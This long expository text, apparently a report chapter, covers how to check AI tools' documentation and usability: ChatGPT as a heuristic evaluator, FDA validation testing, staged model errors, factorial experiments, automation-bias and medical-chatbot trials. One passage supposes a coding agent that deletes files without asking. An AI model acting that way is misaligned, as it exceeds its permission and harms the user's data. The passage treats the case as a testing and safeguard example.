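It can be hard to say who is right, as the case of the logs shows. Users wanted the logs for audits, but the team later found that the logs were adequate and that users could already request them. If some users didn't know this, the fault may lie in the documentation rather than the interface.

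ChatGPT rated the product more severely than people did. On all six dashboards, it gave a 3, meaning a major problem, to four principles, including reversible actions and users' control over the system. For 12 of the 14 principles, it gave every dashboard the same score, even though the dashboards cover tasks as different as uploading a scan and comparing treatment plans. The researchers think the dashboards' shared design probably explains this. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT's comments may reflect patterns in its training data rather than a real application of the principles, and one would expect uniform scores in that case too.

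The developers checked that ChatGPT had read the manuals and screenshots correctly, and the study gives no error rate. Some of ChatGPT's suggestions were still for things the tool largely had, such as checks on uploaded data. Others might have made the tool less safe. For example, ChatGPT suggested letting users save a half-finished request. The developers thought this was reasonable, but users warned that someone might later pick up the wrong patient's draft.

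ChatGPT's skill as an evaluator is hard to judge from this study. People rated its suggestions, but no experts independently evaluated the same version, so nobody knows what it missed. The developers had used Zhang's principles to improve the tool before release, which left few serious faults to find. They also co-wrote the study and scored criticism of their own product. A stronger test would plant known faults in a copy of the software, including a few false sentences in the manual, and count how many the model and a panel of experts each found.

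The exercise still had some practical value, as the discussions led to seven entries in the team's log of possible changes. While checking one suggestion, the developers also noticed that their information icons were inconsistent. Court and colleagues recommend using language models alongside the established methods, and their results don't support a stronger recommendation.

### Cognitive walkthrough

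Heuristic evaluation examines the interface screen by screen and can miss problems that appear only when someone tries to complete a task. In a *cognitive walkthrough*, reviewers choose a task and a type of user, write down the correct sequence of actions, and ask four questions about each action. Suppose a nurse starting her shift needs to find out whether alerts are on for a patient. The correct sequence is to open the patient's record and select the "History" tab.

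1. *Will she try to do this?* Probably not, because nothing on the main screen suggests that alerts can be off.
2. *Will she see how to do it?* The tab is visible once she has opened the record.
3. *Will she connect it with her goal?* Probably not. "History" suggests old illnesses.
4. *Will she understand the result?* The tab shows "Acknowledged 21:40". She needs to know that alerts are off until 05:40.

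The reviewers write down a reason for every "no" and can use these reasons to identify repairs. Here, a label in the main list reading "alerts off until 05:40" would address all four questions. A manual can be checked the same way by a reviewer who has never used the tool. The reviewer tries to complete the task with only the manual's instructions, and notes each missing step and each name that differs from the one on the screen.

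A walkthrough is best at finding what will confuse a newcomer. Reviewers learn little from it about a nurse who has used the tool for three months and presses buttons by habit, or one who is interrupted by a patient halfway through a task. It is also slow, so reviewers usually have to limit it to the critical tasks. And because they start from the correct sequence of actions, they may not notice how tempting a wrong one is.

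### What documentation standards ask for

Several international standards tell developers to make this kind of check, some more strongly than others. The broadest is *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (IEC/IEEE 82079-1, 2019), which covers everything from a tin of paint to a large industrial plant. It treats instructions as part of the product and lists seven qualities they need: completeness, minimalism, correctness, conciseness, consistency, comprehensibility and accessibility. Completeness and minimalism conflict, so a developer has to judge which facts a nurse can do without. The binding part of the standard also describes empirical methods for evaluating instructions, but it applies only where another standard includes or refers to it. The 2019 edition is still current, although ISO's catalogue marks it for revision.

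ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2014), or ISO/IEC 25051, comes closest to two-way tracing. It covers software that customers use as supplied, including cloud services but not open-source software, and it defines the product as the program together with its description and user documentation. The product description, which buyers read before they choose, has to include all known limitations that users may encounter, and every statement in it has to be testable or verifiable. If a test contradicts an advertised claim about performance, the supplier has to fix the software or withdraw the claim. The British standards body lists the 2014 edition as current.

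Letting a supplier withdraw a claim instead of fixing the product can leave the problem in place. If the hospital tool's supplier had advertised that old scores turn grey, it could satisfy the rule by deleting the claim, and the scores would stay white. The duty to describe known limitations should then require the supplier to disclose this. But the standard's examples of limitations are things like the maximum number of records in a file, and a supplier following them might not think of old readings or beta-blockers. The standard also states that it doesn't set minimum safety requirements.

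ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), number 26513, covers the review and testing of documentation, which it defines to include error messages and user interfaces. It recommends that developers test, distribute and maintain the software and its documentation together, and retest the documentation when they upgrade the product. It places task analysis early in the work, before drafting. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), is a final draft dated August. The scope of an earlier draft, by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2025), includes "embedded user assistance", which could arguably cover what an AI assistant tells users about itself.

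### Asking designers what guidance they gave

An outside assessor has to find out whether a developer did any of this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* has a grading scheme that covers guidance for end users, and it also provides interview questions. Assessors ask designers what guidance they gave end users and whether anyone has stored it. They ask deployers how they trained those users, and they ask the users how they turn the system's output into a decision. They also collect the documentation itself. For a high grade, the team must have considered in its guidance whom the system works for and whom it doesn't, as established in testing, which is roughly the system-to-manual half of tracing.

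The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinion.

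The interviews did reveal problems. One user of the housing system wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it. The experts mostly thought the framework was sound and usable, though one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI.

However, the trial was a weak check on guidance. The researchers didn't collect the systems' documentation, so they couldn't compare what designers described with what they had written. None of the four people interviewed about the tagging tool was an end user, so the researchers also couldn't ask that system's users whether they had received the guidance. Interviewees' memories were a poor substitute for documents, because both projects had lost staff and one person found it hard to answer questions about work from long before. A designer could also honestly report having written clear guidance that never reached the housing office.

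### When behaviour varies or changes

Reviewers can nearly confirm the statement "An alert appears when a patient's score reaches 60" by testing three patients, because the answer is fixed. They need more tests for "The tool identifies patients who will need intensive care", because the result can differ between patients. If the model flags 80% of the patients who will need intensive care, a test on one of them will usually seem to confirm the statement and will sometimes seem to refute it. The answer may also change when the developer updates the model, even if the manual stays the same. Reviewers can therefore confirm that a manual matches an AI system only for a stated version, and they have to repeat the check after an update as part of post-release monitoring.

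A developer can still make such a claim testable by stating a rate and a population. Suppose the manual says: "On adult general wards, with the threshold at 60, model 2.3 flags at least 80% of patients who will need intensive care within twelve hours." Reviewers collect records of such patients that the developer didn't use in training. Before looking at the results, they decide to accept the claim only if the lower end of the margin of error is above 80%. If the model flags 340 of 400 patients, or 85%, the lower limit at the usual 95% confidence level is

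0.85 − 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.82

and the claim passes. If it flags 85 of 100, the rate is the same but the lower limit is about 0.79, so the evidence is too weak. When only one patient in 50 needs intensive care, finding 400 of them takes about 20,000 records.

The population matters as much as the rate. Suppose the tool flags 80% of patients who will need intensive care and 5% of those who won't, and the manual states that one alert in three is real. On a ward where 3% of patients need intensive care, the share of real alerts is

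0.80 × 0.03 / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) ≈ 0.33

and the sentence is true. On a ward where only 1% do, the share falls to 0.14, or one in seven. The software is identical, but the manual is now wrong.

An average can also hide a group in which the model misses many patients. If patients on beta-blockers make up a tenth of those who deteriorate, and the model flags only 40% of them, it can still reach 80% overall by flagging about 84% of the others. Reviewers should therefore test the claim separately for groups in which the model might do worse. They should add any group with a much lower rate to the list of limits that the manual needs to state.

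Claims that something never happens are the hardest to support. Suppose a coding agent's help page promises that it never deletes a file without asking, and reviewers see no such deletion in 300 tasks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would still be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 deletions in a million tasks. The developer could keep testing, but a better solution is to take the decision away from the model. If ordinary software blocks every deletion until the user agrees, reviewers can inspect the block and test it like the alert threshold, provided it covers every way the agent could delete a file.

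Even a well-tested detection rate may be of little use on a ward. A nurse who reads that the tool flags at least 80% of patients can't tell which ones it will miss. If she instead reads "The tool may miss one patient in five, so keep up your rounds", she learns the same rate and what to do about it. Reviewers can check the rate, but they need to watch nurses at work to find out whether the rounds continue.

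## Usability validation with representative operators

A reviewer can predict that nurses will misread the "Acknowledge" button, but the developer has to watch nurses use the tool to find out whether they do. Makers of medical devices do this in two stages. They run early tests, called *formative evaluations*, to help designers improve an unfinished product. They then assess the finished product in a usability validation test.

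### Early tests and the final test

An early test can be informal. A designer might show five nurses a sketch of the alert screen, ask them to think aloud as they use it, and change the sketch the same afternoon. The FDA allows a company's own employees to take part in these early tests, but warns that their results can be misleading if they already know the device or hesitate to criticise it.

*Validating the Safe and Effective Use of a Neurorehabilitation System (InTandem)* describes early tests of a device that stroke survivors use at home to improve their walking. Seventy survivors took part over two phases. The designers found that the clips for attaching sensors to shoes required too much strength and dexterity. The "pause" and "skip" buttons also needed improvement, as did the instructions for the part of a session in which the sensors measure the user's walking rhythm.

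In the final test, participants get the same screen, labels, manual and training that customers will get. Company employees can't take part, except in rare cases. FDA also rules out having participants think aloud, because people don't normally work that way. If the test exposes a serious fault that a better design could reduce, the developer has to change the design and test the changed parts again, not just promise a fix in the next version. The test that exposed the fault then counts as one of the early tests.

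### How a validation test works

The developer of the hospital tool would begin with the critical tasks from its use-related risk analysis, such as noticing an alert and judging how old a score is. A task that nurses perform once a year still belongs in the test if an error could cause serious harm. Tasks can also come from incidents with similar products. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* based its scenarios partly on reports to FDA between 2021 and 2023 about devices of the same type.

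Testers then arrange the tasks in the order of normal work and decide what counts as success. *Iterative Development, Validation, and Certification of a Smartphone System* describes ten test cases for a smartphone tool that checks newborn babies for jaundice, based on misuse identified in the risk analysis. The researchers set the pass and fail criteria in advance, and sixteen health workers then worked through the cases using a baby doll.

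Each distinct group of operators needs its own participants. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks, or if differences in age, skill or training are likely to change how they use the device. The hospital tool has at least three groups, since nurses answer alerts, doctors take the nurses' calls and technicians set the threshold. At 15 people per group, the developer has to recruit at least 45.

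Participants get the same half-hour training session that new staff will get. If most nurses will start work without training, the participants get none either. FDA wants a gap between training and the test because people forget what they have learned. An hour is sometimes enough, but the gap may have to be a day or more. The manual is on the desk, and nobody tells the participants to read it. This tests the explanation of "Acknowledge" on page 22 under realistic conditions.

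During the test, the room should resemble a ward at night, with dim light, other alarms and interruptions. The facilitator doesn't help participants. Observers record use errors, repeated attempts and *close calls*, in which a participant makes a dangerous error but corrects it before it causes harm. They time a task only if speed matters to the patient.

Some of what operators need to know doesn't show in their behaviour. A nurse may never rely on the score for a pregnant patient only because the test didn't include one. Testers therefore also ask questions about the instructions that don't give the answer away. "For which patients would you not rely on this score?" is a better question than "Is the score reliable for pregnant patients?" A correct answer shows that the nurse knows the limit, though she may still forget it when she is busy.

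Finally, testers interview the participants and trace every use error to its cause. In an invented example from FDA, three people begin flushing an infusion tube while it is still attached to the patient. They say the on-screen options confused them, and two others who made no error report the same confusion. After a redesign, nobody makes the error. In another example, several participants don't disinfect a finger before pricking it for a blood test. They have read the warning, but one says, "that's just not how I do it." Changing the device probably wouldn't help, so FDA would accept the remaining risk.

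An error can also come from the test itself, for instance if a nurse ignores a simulated patient because it is obviously a mannequin. FDA allows developers to set such errors aside as *test artifacts*. Developers can also use this label to dismiss bad results, so a long list of artifacts should make a reader suspicious. FDA treats a long list as a sign that the test may have been too unrealistic and may need repeating.

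If participants fail a critical task, FDA doesn't accept a new warning in the manual or another training slide as a remedy unless the developer has new test data showing that it works.

### What 15 participants can show

If a share *p* of operators would make a certain error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that the participants are a random sample of operators and don't influence one another.

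| Share of operators who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 people will therefore probably reveal a common error, but it has only about an even chance of revealing one that affects one operator in twenty. A clean result is also weaker than it looks. If nobody makes the error, the 95% upper limit on its true frequency is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

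1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

In a hospital with 200 nurses, up to 36 of them might still make it.

The minimum of 15 per group comes from FDA's 2016 guidance, which adds that some types of device may need more. FDA supports the number with an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003. Sixty people with varying computer experience used a piece of software, and Faulkner calculated how many of its known problems smaller samples of them would have found:

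| Sample size | Average share of problems found | Lowest share in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

These figures are compatible with those in the first table, although they look much better. Most of the problems in Faulkner's software must have been common, and the list left out any problem that none of the 60 users encountered. For a medical device, the missing 3% might include an error that kills a patient.

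FDA issued a new edition of the guidance in August 2026. According to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), an article from the consultancy Emergo by UL, this was the first revision since 2016 and doesn't fundamentally change what FDA expects of validation tests. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists new definitions and a revised section on documentation among the changes. FDA had announced both in a draft of a companion document, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), which did not propose a new sample size. The minimum of 15 participants therefore probably still stands.

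Such a small number makes sense because the test is meant to find the causes of errors. Suppose one nurse in 15 silences a patient's alerts and explains that she took "Acknowledge" to mean "I have seen this". The developer has a good reason to rename the button. Her error is nearly useless for estimating how many nurses will do the same, because the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 32%. FDA therefore sets no acceptable error rate. It expects the results to show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could reduce.

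A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool may still want to know the rate, which a passed validation test doesn't provide. Estimating rates or comparing two designs requires an experiment with more people.

### A cardiac arrest predictor tested by 22 nurses

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Kim and Jang, 2026) reports a validation test of a real product similar to the invented hospital tool. Every 30 minutes, the software uses a patient's age and vital signs to calculate a cardiac arrest risk score between 0 and 100. The central monitor puts a yellow border around scores above 40 and a red one around scores above 70. It also shows how many minutes old the score is.

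The participants were 22 intensive-care nurses in South Korea, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. After 15 minutes of training and a 10-minute break, they worked through 18 tasks in a simulated nurses' station, including three that the researchers had classed as critical. The researchers aimed for a success rate of at least 70%, and counted nurses who struggled or corrected their own errors as successful.

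| Task | Critical | Nurses who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an alarm | Yes | 100% |
| Check the patient's breathing and heart rates | Yes | 91% |
| Check how severe an alarm is | Yes | 73% |
| Find the patient's past alarms | No | 68% |
| Find the trend in the risk score | No | 55% |
| Set the scores at which alarms appear | No | 45% |

The overall success rate was 90%, but 12 of the 22 nurses failed to set the alarm limits because the button was hard to see. Oh and colleagues attributed failures to find past alarms and trends to poorly visible buttons, trouble locating information on the screen and unfamiliarity with the device. They traced other errors to the alarm colours. The nurses' previous system used red, yellow and cyan, but the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow, so the meaning of steady yellow had apparently changed.

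The test was therefore useful for finding causes, but the 70% target is harder to defend. Six of the 22 nurses failed to judge an alarm's severity correctly, and the task still met the target, although the researchers thought an error on it could lead to death or permanent injury. The researchers expect training and experience to reduce the colour errors, which is plausible but untested. Under FDA's guidance, they would need either new data or an argument that a better design was impractical.

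The choice of critical tasks is also debatable. Setting the alarm limits was not on the critical list, although a nurse who sets the limit at 90 instead of 70 could delay the response to a dying patient. If this task had been on the list, the product would have missed even the 70% target on a critical task.

As the researchers describe them, none of the tasks involved a wrong score. All 22 nurses succeeded in the two tasks that required checking the score, but that shows only that they could find and read it. They might have trusted the score just as readily if the model had badly underestimated a patient's risk.

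### Golden crews and three kinds of evidence

Military testers also have to decide who should take part. A *golden crew* is a hand-picked team, often one that has worked with a system throughout its development. Its members know which messages to ignore and which switches to try twice. In 2024 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a framework for testing human systems integration in AI-enabled systems. The framework calls for representative crews instead of golden crews.

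The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose 20% of ordinary operators would misread a display, but only 2% of experts would. A test with 15 ordinary operators reveals the fault with a probability of 96%. With 15 experts, the probability falls to

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

and the testers will probably report that the display works. Recruiting more experts is an expensive way to make up for this, since it would take about 150 of them to reach a 95% chance.

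The framework also links what operators do with what they report in surveys and how they explain their actions in interviews. Any one of these kinds of evidence can mislead testers who use it alone.

Evaluators can't tell why operators act as they do just by watching them. An analyst who rejects a false target on a drone image may have spotted the mistake, or she may reject everything the software marks. People can also complete a task correctly despite a confusing screen, and only an interview shows how close they came to an error.

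Operators can rate a system highly in surveys even when they perform poorly with it. The nurses in South Korea gave the cardiac arrest predictor an average of 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, although more than half of them had failed to set its alarm limits. On a standard usability questionnaire, the same nurses gave it only 67.3 out of 100, which counts as "OK". Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) point out in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* that self-reports are prone to bias and depend on people's ability to notice and describe their own state. They suggest adding measurements such as heart rate, but these are ambiguous on their own because very different causes can produce similar signs of arousal.

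Interviews depend on what participants noticed and remember. According to the FDA, some people are unaware of their errors, and others can't explain them or give unhelpful explanations. A participant may also make up a sensible reason for an error to avoid looking careless.

Linking the evidence means comparing each operator's decision, trust rating and explanation for the same event. Suppose two analysts each accept a false target. The first rates her trust in the software at 6 out of 7 and explains that she thought it had checked the image against a second sensor. She misunderstood what the software does, so the display or the manual needs to change. The second rates his trust at 2 and explains that the procedure gives him only a minute to decide. He needs more time or permission to leave a case open. Evaluators who looked only at the average trust rating of 4 would miss both problems.

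The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook adds *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, to the things worth testing during development. Testers can't measure it with a single trust rating, because high trust is appropriate when the system is right but dangerous when it is wrong. They need to observe operators in both situations.

### Staging the model's mistakes

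FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices makes a similar point for medicine. Henry and Forton (2026) explain in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* that a validation test should check whether users recognise when to question or override an output. Clinicians using a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, should understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is in it.

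A validation test therefore has to include wrong outputs, but testers can't count on the model to produce them at convenient moments. If the hospital tool misses one deteriorating patient in 20, and each of 15 nurses sees four such patients during a session, the whole test will contain about three misses. At least 12 of the nurses will probably never face one. The developer has to stage the failure:

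1. Choose a real type of error from the model tests, such as a low score for a patient on beta-blockers who is bleeding internally.
2. Give the nurse a fair chance to notice it, for example through a falling blood pressure on the chart and an actor who complains of feeling faint.
3. Feed the wrong score through the finished interface, so that nothing else on the screen looks unusual.
4. Let the nurse see several correct scores first, as she would on a ward.
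5. Decide beforehand what counts as success, such as examining the patient within ten minutes despite the low score.

Other sessions should contain a false alarm, a frozen score or a missing one, because each calls for a different response.

Participants who expect a failure will look for it. If the invitation mentions "detecting AI errors", nurses may check every score against the chart, which few would do on a night shift. The FDA warns that test participants can be unrealistically careful even without such a hint. If an ethics committee agrees, testers can truthfully tell participants that the test covers the whole tool, then explain the planted error afterwards. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents used a similar arrangement.

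A nurse who has caught one wrong score will probably distrust the next, so testers should analyse each participant's first failure separately. But if 15 nurses each see only one of three types of failure, five see each type, and the chance of observing a response error that 10% of nurses would make falls from 79% to 41%. Showing all three types to every nurse keeps the sample at 15 but makes the second and third results too favourable. The cleanest solution is to recruit 45 nurses, 15 for each type, but many developers will be reluctant to pay for that.

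When test participants are more alert than real operators, a failure in the test is stronger evidence than a success. If careful, well-rested participants overlook the bleeding patient, tired nurses on a real ward probably will too, but if the participants notice him, it is much less certain that the nurses would.

Testing on a real ward would remove some of this doubt. Wekenborg and colleagues argue for measuring how clinicians work with AI in practice, because laboratory findings often don't carry over. FDA accepts tests in actual use when simulation is inadequate, though it notes that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. But no ethics committee should let testers show a nurse a falsely low score for a real patient who is bleeding. Simulation is therefore the only way to see how operators respond to the most dangerous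 model errors before those errors occur in real use.

General-purpose assistants are harder to test because their answers vary. If testers use recorded answers, every participant faces the same mistake but can't ask a follow-up question that might expose it. A live model lets participants ask anything, but one may get a false answer and the next a correct one. Testers could begin with a recorded false answer and then switch to the live model, as long as they save the full conversation for analysis.

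A developer that updates its model may need to repeat the usability test. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing, officials discussed software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the developer improves the detection algorithm and changes nothing else that users see or do, it needs to send FDA only a short justification and a summary of its human factors work. The officials stressed that this applies to what developers submit to FDA, and that developers still have to decide when to test. If the new version finds more lesions overall but starts to miss flat ones, doctors who have learned to check for small ones may not check for flat ones, and the developer should simulate the new error in a test with a new group of doctors.

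## Experiments that separate the effects of model, interface and instructions

A usability validation test can reveal that a screen confuses people, but it is too small to show how many errors a better screen would prevent, or whether rewriting the manual would prevent more. To find out, researchers have to change one part of the system, keep the rest the same and compare what operators do.

### The attribution problem in clinical trials

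Suppose a hospital runs a trial of the alert tool, and a patient dies an hour after the tool gave him a score of 22. If the published report states only that "nurses used the AI system", readers can't tell whether the model misjudged correct data or a nurse, contrary to her training, typed his blood pressure into the wrong field.

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* that without a clear description of how people work with the AI, readers may be unable to tell an AI error from "human deviation from the instructed procedure". Their paper presents CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reports of finished trials. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the same warning in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which presents SPIRIT-AI,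 a checklist for the plans researchers write before a trial begins.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to a general checklist for randomised trials. Several of them concern the parts around the model:

| What the report should describe | In a trial of the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| The version of the algorithm, and any change during the trial | Model 2.3 throughout |
| How people handle the input data, with their training and instructions | Nurses type in blood pressure by hand, after a half-hour session |
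| How the output leads to a decision | At a score of 60, a nurse examines the patient for fifteen minutes |
| Decisions that departed from the plan | On busy nights, nurses skipped seven of fifteen examinations |
| An analysis of errors, or the reason for not doing one | The tool gave low scores to patients on beta-blockers |

Journal editors told the group behind the checklists that such details were often missing from the trial reports they received.

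With a report like this, a reader can often work out what went wrong for one patient. But researchers can complete every item for a trial that compares the whole tool with no tool, and the overall result still won't show which part produced it. Cruz Rivera and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of method to the researchers. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients whom staff monitored with CONCERN, an early warning tool, were roughly 25% more likely to go to intensive care than patients with usual care. The model, its display and the staff's response may all have contributed to that difference, and the figure, like most overall results, doesn't separate their effects.

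### A factorial design with two screens and two manuals

In a *factorial design*, researchers test every combination of the parts they want to compare. Suppose nurses too often rely on scores that the hospital tool has computed from old readings. The developer has a new screen, which shows the age of the oldest reading beside the score, and a new manual, which tells nurses to measure again if a reading is more than two hours old. Researchers assign nurses at random to one of four combinations and count how often they rely on an outdated score. The error rates are invented:

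| | Old manual | New manual | Errors the new manual prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| New screen | 24% | 6% | 18 points |
| Errors the new screen prevents | 6 points | 14 points | |

The new manual prevents almost twice as many errors with the new screen as with the old one. Nurses learn the two-hour rule from the new manual, but with the old screen they have to search the record for the age of each reading. The new screen shows the age, but without the new manual nurses don't know how old is too old. Statisticians call this dependence an *interaction*, and here it is 18 − 10 = 8 points.

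A developer who tested each change separately would expect the two together to cut the error rate by 10 + 6 = 16 percentage points, to 14%. The actual rate with both is 6%. If the hospital accepted no more than 10%, the developer might drop both changes, because neither reaches that level by itself. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If the new screen displayed the two-hour rule, a manual with the same rule would add very little.

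Comparing only the old manual and screen with the new ones would give the correct total of 24 points, but it wouldn't show the developer how much each change contributed. That matters if the manual takes a week to rewrite and the screen takes a year to rebuild.

The drawback is the number of participants. If each nurse makes one decision, about 40 nurses in each of two groups give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30% to 6%. Detecting the interaction with the same chance takes far more. The number of nurses in each of the four groups is roughly

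2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.08² ≈ 750

or 3,000 in all. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. Researchers can reduce the number by having each nurse make many decisions, although decisions by the same nurse resemble one another and so count for less than decisions by different nurses. They can also show every nurse both screens in random order. They shouldn't give her both manuals, since she can't forget the new one when she goes back to the old.

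Adding a second model would double the four combinations to eight, and comparing two training courses would double them again to 16. Researchers therefore have to limit the experiment to parts the developer might change.

### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran an experiment with four such combinations, which they published in the journal npj Digital Medicine. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they describe how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's contribution to the screen varied:

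| | No prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No annotations** | No help from the AI | A percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention |
| **Annotations** | Highlights on the data that mattered for the patient's condition | The percentage and the highlights |

In the study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low. The accuracy of the AI's prediction varied between cases, so the researchers could compare good and bad model output on the same screen.

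Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% is possible because the percentages measure how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that nurses worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

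Shown alone, the annotations affected nurses in a similar way to the predictions, but less strongly. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even though the highlighted data sometimes didn't support the prediction and so could have helped nurses notice that it was wrong. Rayo attributes this to the prediction, a solid red bar that "swept everything else away". A developer who had tested the annotations only on their own would have expected them to influence nurses on the finished screen too.

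Separate tests of the nurses and the model would also have been misleading. Nurses often followed the model on some cases where it did badly, even though nurses without AI found those cases easy. Separate tests would have suggested that the nurses would correct it. The researchers' further analysis suggests that the nurses didn't reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, so laziness alone can't explain this form of automation bias.

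Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method *joint activity testing*. Testers give people and the AI a range of increasingly difficult cases, including some in which the AI does well, some in which it is mediocre and some in which it fails, and they report the results for each kind separately. An average can hide the failures. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and one in ten reduced it by 108%, the average would be

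0.90 × 60 − 0.10 × 108 ≈ 43% better

and a hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to worry about the tenth patient. The researchers admit that the method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, and needs expertise. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, a review of ways to design machines that work with people, called their research promising but not yet definitive in 2024, before the nurse study appeared.

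The experiment is strong evidence about the display it tested, which the researchers built to resemble products in use. It isn't known whether a grey bar or a sentence would have had the same effect. Most participants were undergraduates who judged past cases remotely, with no patient depending on them. Working nurses might be more sceptical or more tired. The university's release concludes that good AI performance and brief training aren't enough for safety, but training was the same across all four versions, so the comparison can't show how much more training would have helped.

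### The public and medical chatbots

The participants in the nurse study received a prediction without having to ask for it. People who use a general-purpose assistant first have to describe their problem, and how they describe it can affect the quality of the answer. They can also misread the answer.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants selected to represent UK adults. Doctors wrote the medical scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (Free Malaysia Today, *AI chatbots give bad health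 advice, research finds*, 2026). A control group used whatever else they liked, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports how the results compared:

| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 95% | Less than 35% |
| Chose the right action | About 56% | About 44% |

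Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the control group did as well as the people with a model. A subheading in the Oxford release describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines", but the finding reported below it is only that they were no better.

The trial varied the source of help and held the scenarios and questions fixed. Comparing the models alone with people using them shows roughly where the errors arise. In identifying the condition, the models alone fell 5 points short of a perfect score, and people using them scored about 60 points lower than the models. In choosing the action, the models fell 44 points short, and people scored only about 12 points lower than the models. A better interface could therefore help far more with identifying the condition, whereas good advice on what to do also needs a better model. The division isn't strict,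 because people can correct a model as well as misunderstand it.

Bean and colleagues identify three difficulties in the conversations. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and users struggled to tell good information from bad in the replies. Changes to the interface might help users provide the right information and judge the replies. For instance, the assistant could ask about symptoms before it answers. Sensitivity to wording is a property of the model, and developers can measure it without participants.

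Researchers could estimate the size of each loss by reading the conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right condition appeared in 70 of 100 conversations and users chose it in 35. Compared with the models' 95 correct answers, 25 would have been lost because the model never named the condition to the user, and 35 because the user didn't choose it. Real numbers would show where correct answers were lost, but not whether a list of questions about symptoms would reduce these losses. To test that, researchers would have to give the list to a random half of the users.

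Participants read about an illness instead of having it, which could have made their results better or worse than those of real patients. A person with real chest pain can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to type carefully. The study appeared in February 2026 but tested models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer answers, but a higher score on medical exams wouldn't be evidence of that.

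### A reading procedure for mammograms

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the hospital changed the whole way in which radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure that replaced this for half of the women:

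1. An AI product called Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then with them.
4. They recall the women with the highest 1% of scores for more tests, unless the AI's finding is an obvious false alarm.
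5. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging may read alone.

This description includes the software version, the thresholds, what radiologists saw and what the researchers told them to do, much as CONSORT-AI recommends. Another hospital could copy the procedure from it.

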